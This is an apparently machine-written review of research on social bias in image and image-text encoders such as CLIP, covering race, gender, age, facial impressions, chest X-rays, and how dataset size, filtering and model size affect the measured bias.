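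The choice of photos can reverse a result. With six photos per group, iGPT placed African Americans slightly closer to pleasant images, but with 40 photos per group from an image search, it placed White people much closer (1.16). Its association between men and science fell from 0.44 to 0.00 when half the men and half the women pictured were Black. It also linked Black men with career and White men with family (0.89). Steed and Caliskan ran these tests only on iGPT, so they don't show how stable SimCLR's results are.

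The link between Black people and weapons needs particular caution. It rests on six faces per group, and Sirotkin and colleagues found that most of the associations they examined remained after they scrambled the photos' pixels. The similar darkness of the metal and the skin might be enough to produce the effect. The career result is more convincing because it uses more photos and because Brinkmann and colleagues found the same association in MoCo. It shows that an encoder can link gender with career without training on captions. Steed and Caliskan suggest that the encoder learns this link from the settings in which men and women are photographed. They cite an analysis of OpenImages, another collection of photos from Flickr, which found women more often in homes and hotels and men more often in industrial scenes.

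### Race, sex and age in X-rays

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do. According to research summarised in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), the networks can do this even when the image is heavily corrupted. They can also identify sex and age.

Askari and Golnari tested whether this information affects diagnosis, using data from 15,000 patients in each of two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. They trained small classifiers to detect disease from the embeddings of three frozen encoders. One was BiomedCLIP, a contrastive image-text model for medicine. The other two, DINOv2 and its radiology counterpart RAD-DINO, were trained on images alone. On CheXpert, they then erased most of the information a linear probe could use to predict sex, race or age.

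The erasure reduced differences between age groups in underdiagnosis rates, the share of ill patients a classifier labels healthy. This is better evidence of harm than a successful probe, because changing the embeddings changed the errors. But it doesn't show that the classifiers used age itself, because removing everything linearly related to age also removes correlates of age, which may include signs of disease.

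The same researchers found no link between how easily a patient's demographics could be read and the privacy risk that an attacker could tell the patient had been in the training data. All 72 associations they tested on CheXpert were statistically equivalent to zero. The type of classifier mattered far more. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the attack reached an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a small neural network that diagnosed about equally well.

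Other comparisons of group performance give mixed results. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared several encoders on CheXpert by sex and age and found some gaps in most of them. DINOv2 had no significant gap for any subgroup, but it also had the lowest median score. Earlier research found gaps between patient groups in CheXzero, a contrastive model that learns from X-rays and their reports.

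Ordinary supervised classifiers have similar gaps. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one such network did better on men than on women in three datasets, and best on patients aged 40 to 64. The paper points out that younger and older patients were under-represented in the training data, which may explain the age gap. Some patient groups therefore get worse results, but these comparisons don't show that contrastive training is the reason.

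### Occupations and gender

Radford and colleagues, who introduced CLIP, acknowledged that it had learned "many social biases" from unfiltered web data. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) examined some of these biases on photos of members of Congress, using 300 occupations as labels. At a probability threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women were sensible, such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

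With a second set of labels, taken from three commercial image-recognition services, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women. Three were words for television presenters and the fourth was "judge", so CLIP didn't attach every high-status occupation more often to men.

Someone who sees only the top answer would rarely see a label with a probability of 0.5%. Such labels matter more for search, because a search engine ranks every photo by these scores, including the low ones.

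Occupational stereotypes remain strong in much newer systems. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested which person a model picks out when given an occupation. SAM 3, which outlines whatever a text describes, chose a woman 46.1 percentage points more often for stereotypically female occupations than for stereotypically male ones. The difference was 40.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL, an assistant that accepts images, and 28.4 points for SteerViT, an image encoder that users can direct with text. But SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL chose women about half the time when the text was only "the person". A model can therefore have strong occupational stereotypes without treating men as the default, which is a reason to measure association bias and representation bias separately.

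### Crime and non-human labels

Agarwal and colleagues also had CLIP classify 10,000 cropped faces from FairFace. The labels were combinations of race and gender, plus three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal" and three kinds of ape). The table shows how often CLIP assigned each kind of label.

| Perceived group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
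|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Black faces received dehumanising labels almost twice as often as those of any other group, but White faces received crime labels most often. This is the reverse of the pattern in LAION-400M, where crime words are less common in captions for people perceived as White. OpenAI trained this CLIP model on a different dataset, but competition between labels may also explain the result. If CLIP matches a White face only weakly to "White man", a crime label can more easily score highest.

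*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this explanation. In CLIP models trained on two billion image-text pairs, the scores for "White" had on average no correlation with people's judgments of how White a face was, while the scores for "Black" had a correlation of 0.41 with judgments of how Black it was.

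Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% versus 9.8%), and people under 20 more often than those aged 20 to 60 (about 18% versus 12%). The age result depended heavily on which labels were available. When the researchers added "child" as an option, the share of people aged 10 to 19 receiving either a crime-related or a non-human label halved, from 29.5% to 14.7%, even though the embeddings were the same.

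More recent results on race and crime vary by model. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, crime words directed SteerViT to a Black person 9.2 points more often than occupation words did, and "monkey" did so 12.8 points more often than "dog". Both effects were zero when the text steering was off and mostly grew with its strength. Qwen2.5-VL showed no significant link between race and crime (0.6 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 2.8). CLIPSeg, which builds on CLIP, did not show the link either, but its occupational gender stereotypes were stronger than SteerViT's, so the absence of one stereotype is poor evidence that a model lacks others.

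### Ties, tools and the colour pink

In the Congress photos, CLIP attached words about hair, such as "blonde", more often to women. It was only at the 0.5% threshold that "suit" and "tie" emerged as typical labels for men. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this happened because CLIP gave labels such as "executive" to both men and women at that threshold, so those words no longer distinguished the two.

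Steed and Caliskan found a link between gender and clothing in iGPT. They gave it ten artificial faces cropped below the neck and had it complete the pictures. Of the completions for male faces, 42.5% showed suits or other career-specific clothing. The sample was small, with 40 completions for each gender.

Evidence on cars and tools is more limited. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues plausibly explain CLIP's bias about pilots by suggesting that it links men with machinery, but that explanation isn't a measurement of how strongly CLIP links men with cars. The SimCLR result on tools concerns race, not gender.

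Colours can carry gender associations too. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied assistants that accept images and found that changing a single colour to pink shifted their internal gender association about as much as changing the type of occupation. The paper traces the association to the vision encoder because the pattern was very different when the models received only text, and similar before and after they learned to follow instructions. Changing one colour is a stronger test than comparing different photos because everything else stays the same. The result suggests that removing faces from a dataset would not remove every cue to gender.

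### National identity and sexualised description

CLIP places photos of White faces closer to words for a collective in-group than it does photos of Asian, Latino or Black faces. Wolfe and Caliskan reported this in 2022 in a test of whether CLIP equates being American with being White, according to *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025). The image-only encoders SimCLR and iGPT showed no significant link of this kind, and for Native Americans the effect ran slightly the other way in both. Captions could explain the difference, since nationality is easier to express in words than in a picture, but the image-only tests may also have missed a link because they used at most eight photos per group.

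Ghate and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wolfe and others on how image-text models perpetuate the sexual objectification of women and girls. Captions aren't necessary for this sexualization either. When iGPT completed the artificial faces, 52.5% of its pictures of women showed a bikini or a low-cut top, while 7.5% of its pictures of men showed them shirtless or in a low-cut top. However, iGPT isn't contrastive, and most contrastive encoders can't generate pictures, so there is no equivalent test for SimCLR.

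### Trustworthiness and other facial impressions

People readily judge strangers as trustworthy or clever from their faces, although such judgements are inaccurate. Wolfe and colleagues tested whether 43 CLIP models reproduce these judgements. They used 1,004 artificial faces, each rated by at least 30 online workers on 34 attributes. They scored each face by subtracting its similarity to a caption such as "a photo of someone who is untrustworthy" from its similarity to the opposite caption. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare each model's ranking of the faces with the human ranking. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

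In models trained on two billion pairs, the average correlation was 0.88 for happiness, 0.85 for gender and 0.83 for age. It was 0.48 for attractiveness, 0.42 for "smart" and 0.36 for trustworthiness. There was no agreement for some attributes, such as "well-groomed" (0.12), and a negative correlation for others, such as "alert" (−0.29). The trustworthiness result appeared only in these models, and the correlation was 0.04 in those trained on 400 million pairs.

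The more the human raters agreed about an attribute, the more closely CLIP reproduced their ratings. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between rater agreement and CLIP's closeness to the ratings was 0.72 to 0.76 in each of three model families. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns a bias to the extent that a society shares it.

That reading is reasonable, but some of the correlation would arise anyway, because when raters disagree, their average is noisier and any model will match it less well. Some of the attributes with the highest agreement, such as happiness, are also plainly visible, so recognising what is in a photo accounts for some of the pattern. Race is an exception, because the scores for "Black", "White" and skin colour matched human ratings less well than the raters' agreement would predict.

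CLIP's trustworthiness score for a face may largely reflect whether the person is smiling. In the CLIP model whose attributes Wolfe and colleagues compared in detail, "trustworthy" went together with "happy" and "smart", whereas in human ratings it went with "cute". *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that facial expression affected CLIP's social judgements more than age did, and that lighting affected them about as much as age. It also found unusually extreme judgements of Black women's faces, so expression doesn't fully explain CLIP's judgements.

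Wolfe and colleagues tested whether such impressions differ between White and Black people in images generated by Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, which uses CLIP's text encoders. A classifier trained on the human ratings gave the White people higher scores for looking dominant, electable and attractive. Scores for "smart" and "trustworthy" did not differ significantly. The White people were more often shown outdoors, so the setting may have affected the scores.

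### Do association scores predict search results?

Ghate and colleagues tested whether biased associations in embeddings lead to biased retrieval, using two sizes of CLIP and another image-text model, BLIP-2. They used photos of real people to create 1,000 face images for each of six groups defined by race and gender. They measured how much closer each image lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. Then they retrieved the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words were.

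Within each group, faces with more negative association scores also tended to retrieve more negative words, with an average correlation of 0.81. The average was 0.83 across all 114 analyses, which included searches for images from text and tests without social bias. The link was weaker for some groups. In BLIP-2 searches for pleasant or unpleasant images using group names, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men.

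High correlations are partly expected, because the association score and the search ranking both come from the same cosine similarities. The main correlations also compare images or phrases within one group, so they show that a face with a negative score retrieves negative words, but not that a gap between two groups carries over to the search ranking at full size.

On a standardised scale, Black women (−1.43) and Black men (−1.31) had the most negative average associations. White men and women averaged 0.44 and 0.45, and Asian women had the most positive average (1.21), so the pattern isn't simply a preference for White people.

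The results apply to programs that use the embeddings unchanged. Further training for a particular task often weakens the link between bias in the embeddings and bias in the program's output. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, describe a disagreement among researchers, some of whom consider bias in embeddings harmless because it often does not carry over to later tasks. Ghate and colleagues cite a study of fine-tuned image-text models in which bias in the embeddings did not consistently accompany bias in the later task. An association score is therefore a reasonable warning of bias in a search engine built directly on CLIP, but it is a poor predictor of bias in a hiring tool trained further on its own data.

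### Multilingual versions of CLIP

Most tests of CLIP use English. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tests three multilingual versions in ten languages. M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP replace CLIP's text encoder with a multilingual one, while CAPIVARA-CLIP adapts an already multilingual model using machine-translated captions. The paper measures skew, the relative gap between groups in how strongly a model links them to crime or to traits such as trustworthiness and power.

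They conclude that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart and that languages with grammatical gender increase all types of bias. Their detailed results don't consistently support either claim. For example, the text gives 2.58 as NLLB-CLIP's skew for gender and crime in English, but one table lists that number under gender and power and another lists it under race and crime. The next table averages the skews for gender and crime from the most detailed results, which use FairFace photos.

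| Language of the prompts | M-CLIP | NLLB-CLIP | CAPIVARA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Spanish, French, Slovenian (grammatical gender) | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Turkish, Persian, Finnish (no grammatical gender) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Hindi, Portuguese, Xhosa (fewer captions available) | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

In English, NLLB-CLIP is less skewed than any of the three English-only models, which range from 0.23 to 1.19. Languages with grammatical gender show a higher skew in NLLB-CLIP, mainly because of Slovenian, but a lower skew in M-CLIP. The claim that CAPIVARA-CLIP is most biased in the languages it was designed to help holds for Xhosa (1.22), but not for Hindi (0.16) or Portuguese (0.44).

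A single model can behave very differently from one language to another, so a test in English is weak evidence of its bias in other languages. Some of the variation may come from the test itself. An AI model translated the prompts, and the researchers checked only a few of the translations. Skew is also a ratio, so it can become very large when the smaller score is close to zero, which may explain values such as 17.27 for race and crime in Finnish.

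The published version of the audit adds SigLIP 2, whose developers reduced its gender bias. Al Sahili and colleagues report that the model has smaller skews for traits such as trustworthiness and power, but keeps the associations with crime found in English and strengthens them in Xhosa.

### How strong the evidence is for each link

| Attribute | Entangled feature | Encoder type | Strength of evidence |
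|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Occupation, or career and family | Image-text and image-only | Strong: found in many models, and changing the training data changes it in CLIP |
| Gender | Science and liberal arts | Image-only | Weak: absent in SimCLR, and dependent on the choice of photos in iGPT |
| Gender | Suits and ties | Image-text | Weak: low-probability labels from one CLIP model |
| Gender | The colour pink | Vision encoders of assistants | Moderate: a controlled change, but one study |
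| Gender | Cars and machinery | Image-text | Weak: mostly inferred from the training data |
| Gender | Sexualised description | Image-text and iGPT | Moderate for image-text models, untested in SimCLR |
| Race | Crime | Image-text | Mixed: highest for White faces in one CLIP test, absent in some newer models |
| Race | Non-human labels | Image-text | Moderate: a large gap in CLIP in 2021, though it depends on the labels offered |
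| Race | Weapons and tools | Image-only | Weak: six faces per group, and brightness may explain it |
| Race | Pleasant and unpleasant concepts | Image-text and image-only | Moderate for image-text models, contradictory for image-only ones |
| Race | American identity | Image-text and image-only | Limited for CLIP, not found in image-only encoders |
| Age | Crime and non-human labels | Image-text | Weak: the rate for teenagers halves when "child" is an option |
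| Age | Pleasant and unpleasant concepts | Image-only | Not found, with six photos per group |
| Race, sex and age | Appearance of chest X-rays | Medical encoders of several types | Strong that they are readable, moderate that age-related information affects errors |
| Facial appearance | Trustworthiness | Image-text | Moderate: a modest correlation, only in models trained on two billion pairs |

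## Whether more data, stricter filtering or larger models reduce the bias

Developers usually improve encoders such as CLIP by collecting more image-text pairs, discarding pairs that seem mismatched and training larger networks. All three methods tend to raise accuracy on standard tests. Researchers disagree about whether these methods reduce bias, and some have reached opposite conclusions after testing many of the same published models.

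### A hundred times as many pairs

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the effect of dataset size. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion, and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each dataset. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smallest dataset was repeated 100 times. Models of the same size therefore differed only in the variety of their training data.

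The table shows how often each model preferred the label "Male" to "Female" for random ImageNet photos.

| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Large | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Huge | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

Averaged over the three sizes, the preference was 86.1%, 85.3% and 85.8%. The small changes within each row don't all go in the same direction and are probably noise.

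Associations between gender and occupation did not fall either. The models chose between "nurse" and "doctor", "secretary" and "manager", and three similar pairs of labels for FairFace portraits. For the largest model, the difference between its choices for men and women was no smaller after training on 100 billion image-text pairs than on 10 billion.

The results for accuracy gaps were more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested object recognition on Dollar Street, a set of household photos labelled with the family's income, and on GeoDE, a set of object photos from six world regions. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups after training on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs.

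| Model size | Gap by income | Gap by region |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.5, 29.9, 29.0 | 4.7, 5.5, 4.4 |
| Large | 29.7, 29.8, 30.4 | 3.2, 4.0, 2.8 |
| Huge | 32.2, 33.0, 32.1 | 3.6, 3.0, 2.7 |

The researchers conclude that more data reduces these disparities. Their results support this for regions, where all three model sizes had their smallest gap with 100 billion pairs, although the gaps were small to begin with. The results barely support it for income, where only the base model's gap narrowed noticeably and the other two models' gaps ended about where they started.

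The extra data mainly improved the models' knowledge of less common things. The large model's accuracy at identifying where a Dollar Street photo was taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7% between 10 and 100 billion pairs, whereas the huge model's error rate on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 points. Gender remained easy to predict throughout. The huge model misclassified perceived gender in 5.5% of cases with 1 billion pairs and 4.6% with 100 billion.

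This pattern is expected because the subsets were random samples, which have nearly the same proportions as the whole dataset. The share of "nurse" captions paired with images of women is about the same in 1 billion pairs as in 100 billion. A larger sample improves the model's estimates for rare concepts, but also for stereotyped associations.

### Why "Male" is the default

A word's overall frequency cancels out of the ideal similarity score, so a surplus of men in the data would not by itself explain the "Male" preference. The preference depends on how the words are spread across images. Let $r_M(x)$ be the ratio $p(\text{male}\mid x)/p(\text{male})$ for an image $x$, and $r_F(x)$ the same ratio for "female". An ideal encoder prefers "Male" whenever $r_M(x) > r_F(x)$. This can't be true of every image, because each ratio averages 1 across images, but it can be true of most.

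Suppose, with invented numbers, that "female" appears mainly beside a distinctive 15% of images, such as fashion photos, while "male" is spread more widely. On those images, $r_F$ is 5.5 and $r_M$ is 2.1. On the other 85%, $r_F$ is 0.2 and $r_M$ is 0.8. Both ratios average about 1, and the ideal encoder assigns "Male" to 85% of images.

It is unknown whether real captions look like this. The explanation depends on gender words in captions of pictures without people, but the audits of LAION-400M counted words in captions of pictures with people. The test images also matter, because ImageNet photos are not a random sample of the web.

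Imperfect training could also explain the preference. A hundredfold increase in the variety of examples didn't weaken it, which suggests that the cause wasn't too few different examples of "female". But every model saw the same total number of examples, so the experiment can't rule out errors that persist however varied the data are.

The preference does change with the composition of the data. Tschannen and colleagues report a representation bias of 33% to 37% for SigLIP models of various sizes, and 7% to 20% for most SigLIP 2 models, whose training data they had deliberately debiased. So the data very likely contribute to the male default, even though the number of men in them explains it poorly.

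### From 400 million to two billion pairs

An audit of models trained on LAION found much worse bias with more data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared a model trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B-en, which has two billion English image-text pairs. Both models matched portraits from the Chicago Face Database to labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" rose from 14% with the smaller dataset to 77.4% with the larger one, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2% to 41.3%.

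Al Sahili and colleagues studied the same two datasets using OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and tested OpenAI's original CLIP models. They used FairFace portraits and PATA, a set of 4,934 photos of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. They measured skew, the relative gap between groups, for crime labels and negative labels about communion (traits such as trustworthiness) and agency (traits such as power). In each cell below, the first number is for FairFace and the second is for PATA. B/32 is the smaller encoder and L/14 is the larger.

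| Model and training data | Gender, crime | Gender, communion | Gender, agency | Race, crime | Race, communion | Race, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, OpenAI 400M | 1.19, 1.09 | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.16 | 1.81, 3.59 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.59, 0.14 |
| CLIP L/14, OpenAI 400M | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.20, 0.17 | 5.28, 1.54 | 0.25, 0.39 | 0.16, 0.10 |
| OpenCLIP B/32, LAION-400M | 0.45, 1.86 | 0.50, 0.31 | 0.02, 0.07 | 1.64, 0.69 | 0.37, 0.19 | 0.08, 0.11 |
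| OpenCLIP B/32, LAION-2B | 1.07, 1.98 | 0.34, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.09 | 1.30, 1.34 | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.05, 0.13 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-400M | 2.18, 3.10 | 0.84, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.28 | 2.76, 2.18 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.21, 0.11 |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-2B | 2.65, 1.24 | 0.63, 0.36 | 0.36, 0.12 | 4.02, 4.64 | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.13 |

Moving from 400 million to two billion image-text pairs increased OpenCLIP's bias in 14 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 10. The increases were more consistent for crime, where gender skew and race skew each rose in three of four cases. These results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that the larger dataset increases bias, or the statement in its discussion that every metric got worse.

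The rate of crime labels did not rise in these tests. On FairFace it went from 6% to 5% for the smaller encoder and stayed at 3% for the larger one, and on PATA it went from 8% to 7% for both. This is hard to reconcile with the jump to 77.4%, unless the results depend heavily on the choice of labels and photos. The low rates also make the skews unstable.

LAION-2B is larger, but it was also filtered less strictly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset's makers lowered the similarity threshold for keeping a pair from 0.3 to 0.28. Any difference between the resulting models could come from the looser filter as well as from the larger number of pairs.

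Al Sahili and colleagues also compared data sources, with the number of pairs fixed at 400 million. They state in the abstract that replacing OpenAI's dataset with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew. In their table, however, gender skew rose in 8 of 12 cells, while racial skew rose in 5, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 1. The crime figure fell in three of four cases. In the body of the paper, they also describe OpenCLIP, the model trained on LAION, as more gender-biased. Changing the data source affects bias, but whether bias rises or falls depends on the encoder, the photos and the trait.

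### What a similarity filter keeps

Most large public datasets have passed through a similarity filter like LAION's, in which an existing CLIP model determines which pairs the developers keep.

Hong and colleagues repeated this step on a 12.8-million-pair sample of CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions, and kept the best-scoring 30%. They used commercial face-analysis software to label about 11,000 images that each showed one face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share of the images fell from 41% to 38%. With a second labelling method, based on CLIP embeddings, the surplus of men was smaller but also grew, from 26% to 39%.

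The filter was also unusually likely to remove captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender", and images of older women and younger men. Less expectedly, it dropped images of people labelled Asian most often, followed by those labelled White, Latino and Black. Hong and colleagues caution that some groups' images may come from websites with better captions, so the differences may reflect caption quality rather than the people shown.

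Losing more women than men doesn't necessarily strengthen a stereotype. Let $a(w,g)$ be the share of pairs with word $w$ and gender $g$ that pass the filter, and $a(g)$ the share of all pairs with that gender that pass. Filtering changes the ideal difference between a man's and a woman's score for the word by

$$\ln\frac{a(w,\text{man})/a(\text{man})}{a(w,\text{woman})/a(\text{woman})}$$

This is zero if the filter discards women's images more often but treats all their captions alike. It is positive only if the filter favors images with the word in their captions, relative to all images of the same gender, more for men than for women.

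Hong and colleagues found words with this kind of imbalance. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed the filter more often when they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. In an invented example, if "career" captions passed at 50% for men and 40% for women, with equal pass rates overall, the score difference would grow by 0.22. A filter could therefore amplify an association without anyone adding stereotyped captions.

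Filters can also affect who gets accurate results. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (*No Filter*, 2024) trained SigLIP models either on English pairs only or on pairs from the whole world with captions translated into English. They trained three models of each kind with different random starting points. The English-only models were 29.9% accurate on objects from the poorest homes in Dollar Street and 62.4% accurate on those from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With global data, the gap was 27.4 points.

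Training only on English data improves scores on the usual benchmarks. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.2% to 70.4%, and on COCO, another standard benchmark, it raised the rate of finding the right caption for a photo from 54.0% to 59.3%. A developer who looked only at these scores would choose the English-only model, which served poorer households worse. Pouget and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off by training on global data first and finishing with a short period of English-only training.

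Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about quality filters. They compared three English datasets of 5 billion pairs: one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by a classifier they had trained on web data, and one drawn at random. The CLIP filter gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered datasets did worse than the random one on tests of cultural diversity. The datasets were equal in size, so the loss must come from which pairs the filters kept.

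### The dataset with the largest coefficient

To compare datasets more broadly, Ghate and colleagues collected 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets with 55 architectures. They ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. The tests measured how each model linked pleasant and unpleasant words or images with flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and people grouped by race, gender or age. A positive score meant the model linked flowers, instruments, European Americans, women or young people with pleasantness.

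The researchers then fitted a regression that in simplified form is

$$d=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{dataset}}+\beta_{\text{architecture}}+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\log(\text{dataset size})+u_{\text{test}}+\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the effect size, $u_{\text{test}}$ allows for differences between kinds of test and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Each dataset's coefficient is relative to CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a neutral marker.

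The choice of dataset predicted the scores, but architecture and the number of parameters were not significant predictors at the researchers' threshold of $p<0.01$. DFN had the largest coefficient, 0.608, compared with 0.333 for LAION. The DFN datasets were selected from CommonPool by a neural network trained to recognise useful pairs. Ghate and colleagues conclude that sophisticated filtering tends to increase bias.

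Hong and colleagues' audit makes that conclusion plausible, but the regression is weaker evidence for it than the coefficient suggests. DataComp, which was filtered from CommonPool, had a slightly smaller coefficient (0.360) than CommonPool (0.399), although some CommonPool versions were filtered too. The 95% intervals for DFN and the other large datasets also overlap, so DFN's lead over them is much less certain than its lead over CC12M.

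The regression is also hard to interpret because it uses one coefficient per dataset for all 26 tests. Eight of the tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and a high score on these mostly indicates that the model understands the concepts. These eight tests can't plausibly account for all of DFN's coefficient, because each score would have had to rise by about 2, and the scores average 1.3 to 1.5 and cannot exceed 2. The social tests must therefore contribute, but the eight could still account for much of DFN's lead over LAION.

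Ghate and colleagues correlated the effect sizes with performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, and the results show why pooling the tests is a problem.

| Association with pleasantness | Correlation with task performance |
|---|---|
| Instruments over weapons | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Flowers over insects | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| European Americans over African Americans | 0.35 with images only, mostly not significant otherwise |
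| Women over men | −0.51 with images of people and pleasant words, −0.27 with text only |
| Young people over old people | Mostly not significant |

The strong positive correlations are for objects, and only one social association was reliably stronger in better models. Better models had lower gender scores, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards favouring men. However, the average gender score was 0.36 in favour of women, so a fall towards zero would also mean a weaker bias. The data therefore don't support a general rule that more accurate models are more biased.

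Dataset size had a small positive coefficient of 0.062 ($p=0.037$), which did not meet the researchers' significance threshold. Ghate and colleagues note that Berg and others had earlier compared nine CLIP models and found less bias in those trained on larger datasets. Neither analysis can fully separate size from source, because a larger dataset such as WebLI also differs from CC12M in language, websites and filtering.

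### Larger models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured the worst-group accuracy of 194 public models in zero-shot classification on two benchmarks. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets. On CelebA, models decided whether a person's hair was blond, and the worst group was usually blond men. On UrbanCars, models told city cars from country cars in artificial images where the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could each be misleading. UrbanCars therefore tests reliance on misleading context rather than differences between groups of people.

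The table gives rank correlations across all the models.

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to have better training data, so the CelebA figure of 0.48 doesn't show whether size itself improves accuracy for the worst-served group. To separate the two, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 groups of models that differed only in the size of the image encoder, which allowed 26 comparisons. Larger encoders were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell in 16 comparisons and rose in 10, with an average drop of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars, it fell in 13 and rose in 12, with an average drop of 4.2 points.

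Those 26 comparisons overlap, since a group with four sizes supplies six of them. Keeping only the smallest and largest model from each group leaves 11. In 8 of these, the larger model did worse on CelebA, and the average change was again about −0.6 points. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't help the worst-served group in this task, but the change is too small and uneven to show that size does harm. For example, the worst-group accuracies of four models trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest, were 83.3%, 84.4%, 78.9% and 87.6%.

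The UrbanCars results suggest one reason why larger models reduce bias less than hoped. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the second object both fitted the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger encoders may be better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. If an encoder uses gender as context for an occupation, this ability could strengthen a stereotype.

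Al Sahili and colleagues report that larger CLIP models have less gender skew, while larger OpenCLIP models have more gender and race skew. Most of their OpenCLIP comparisons support this, with skew rising in 18 of 24, falling in 4 and not changing in 2. For CLIP, skew rose in six comparisons and fell in six. CLIP's gender skew for crime dropped sharply on both FairFace and PATA, while its race skew for crime nearly tripled on FairFace and fell by more than half on PATA.

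L/14 has more parameters than B/32, but it also divides images into smaller patches, 14 pixels wide instead of 32, so it processes images in finer detail. Sarridis and colleagues found that patch size matters by itself. In seven matched comparisons, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it slightly on CelebA.

The effect of model size may still depend on the training data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, larger SigLIP models favored "Male" about as often as smaller ones. Among SigLIP 2 models, which were trained on debiased data, representation bias was 17% to 20% at the base size but about 7% at the large size. A larger encoder may fit the patterns in its training data more closely, including a deliberately balanced one.

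### Why the same models get opposite verdicts

Sarridis and colleagues find that training data predict worst-group accuracy better than any other factor. Ghate and colleagues also find that training data matter most, but the two teams disagree about which data are good. Both took most or all of their models from the same public repository, so differences between the models probably don't explain the disagreement. The next table compares their results for datasets that appear in both studies.

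| Dataset | Bias coefficient relative to CC12M (Ghate) | CelebA worst-group accuracy (Sarridis) |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 73.3% (2 billion pairs), 86.2% (5 billion) |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 84.7% |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 81.1% (1 billion) |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.351 | 70.6% |
| LAION | 0.333 | 79.0% (400 million), 76.0% (2 billion) |
| YFCC15M | 0.233 | 41.6% |

The larger DFN dataset produced the highest average worst-group accuracy of any dataset, even though DFN has the largest bias coefficient. YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photos, has the smallest coefficient in the table and by far the lowest accuracy. Accuracy and bias can rise together because a better encoder can recognise hair colour in everyone and still place some groups closer to unpleasant words. An encoder that has learned little will confuse blond men with other people, and its associations between groups and pleasantness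 will also be weak.

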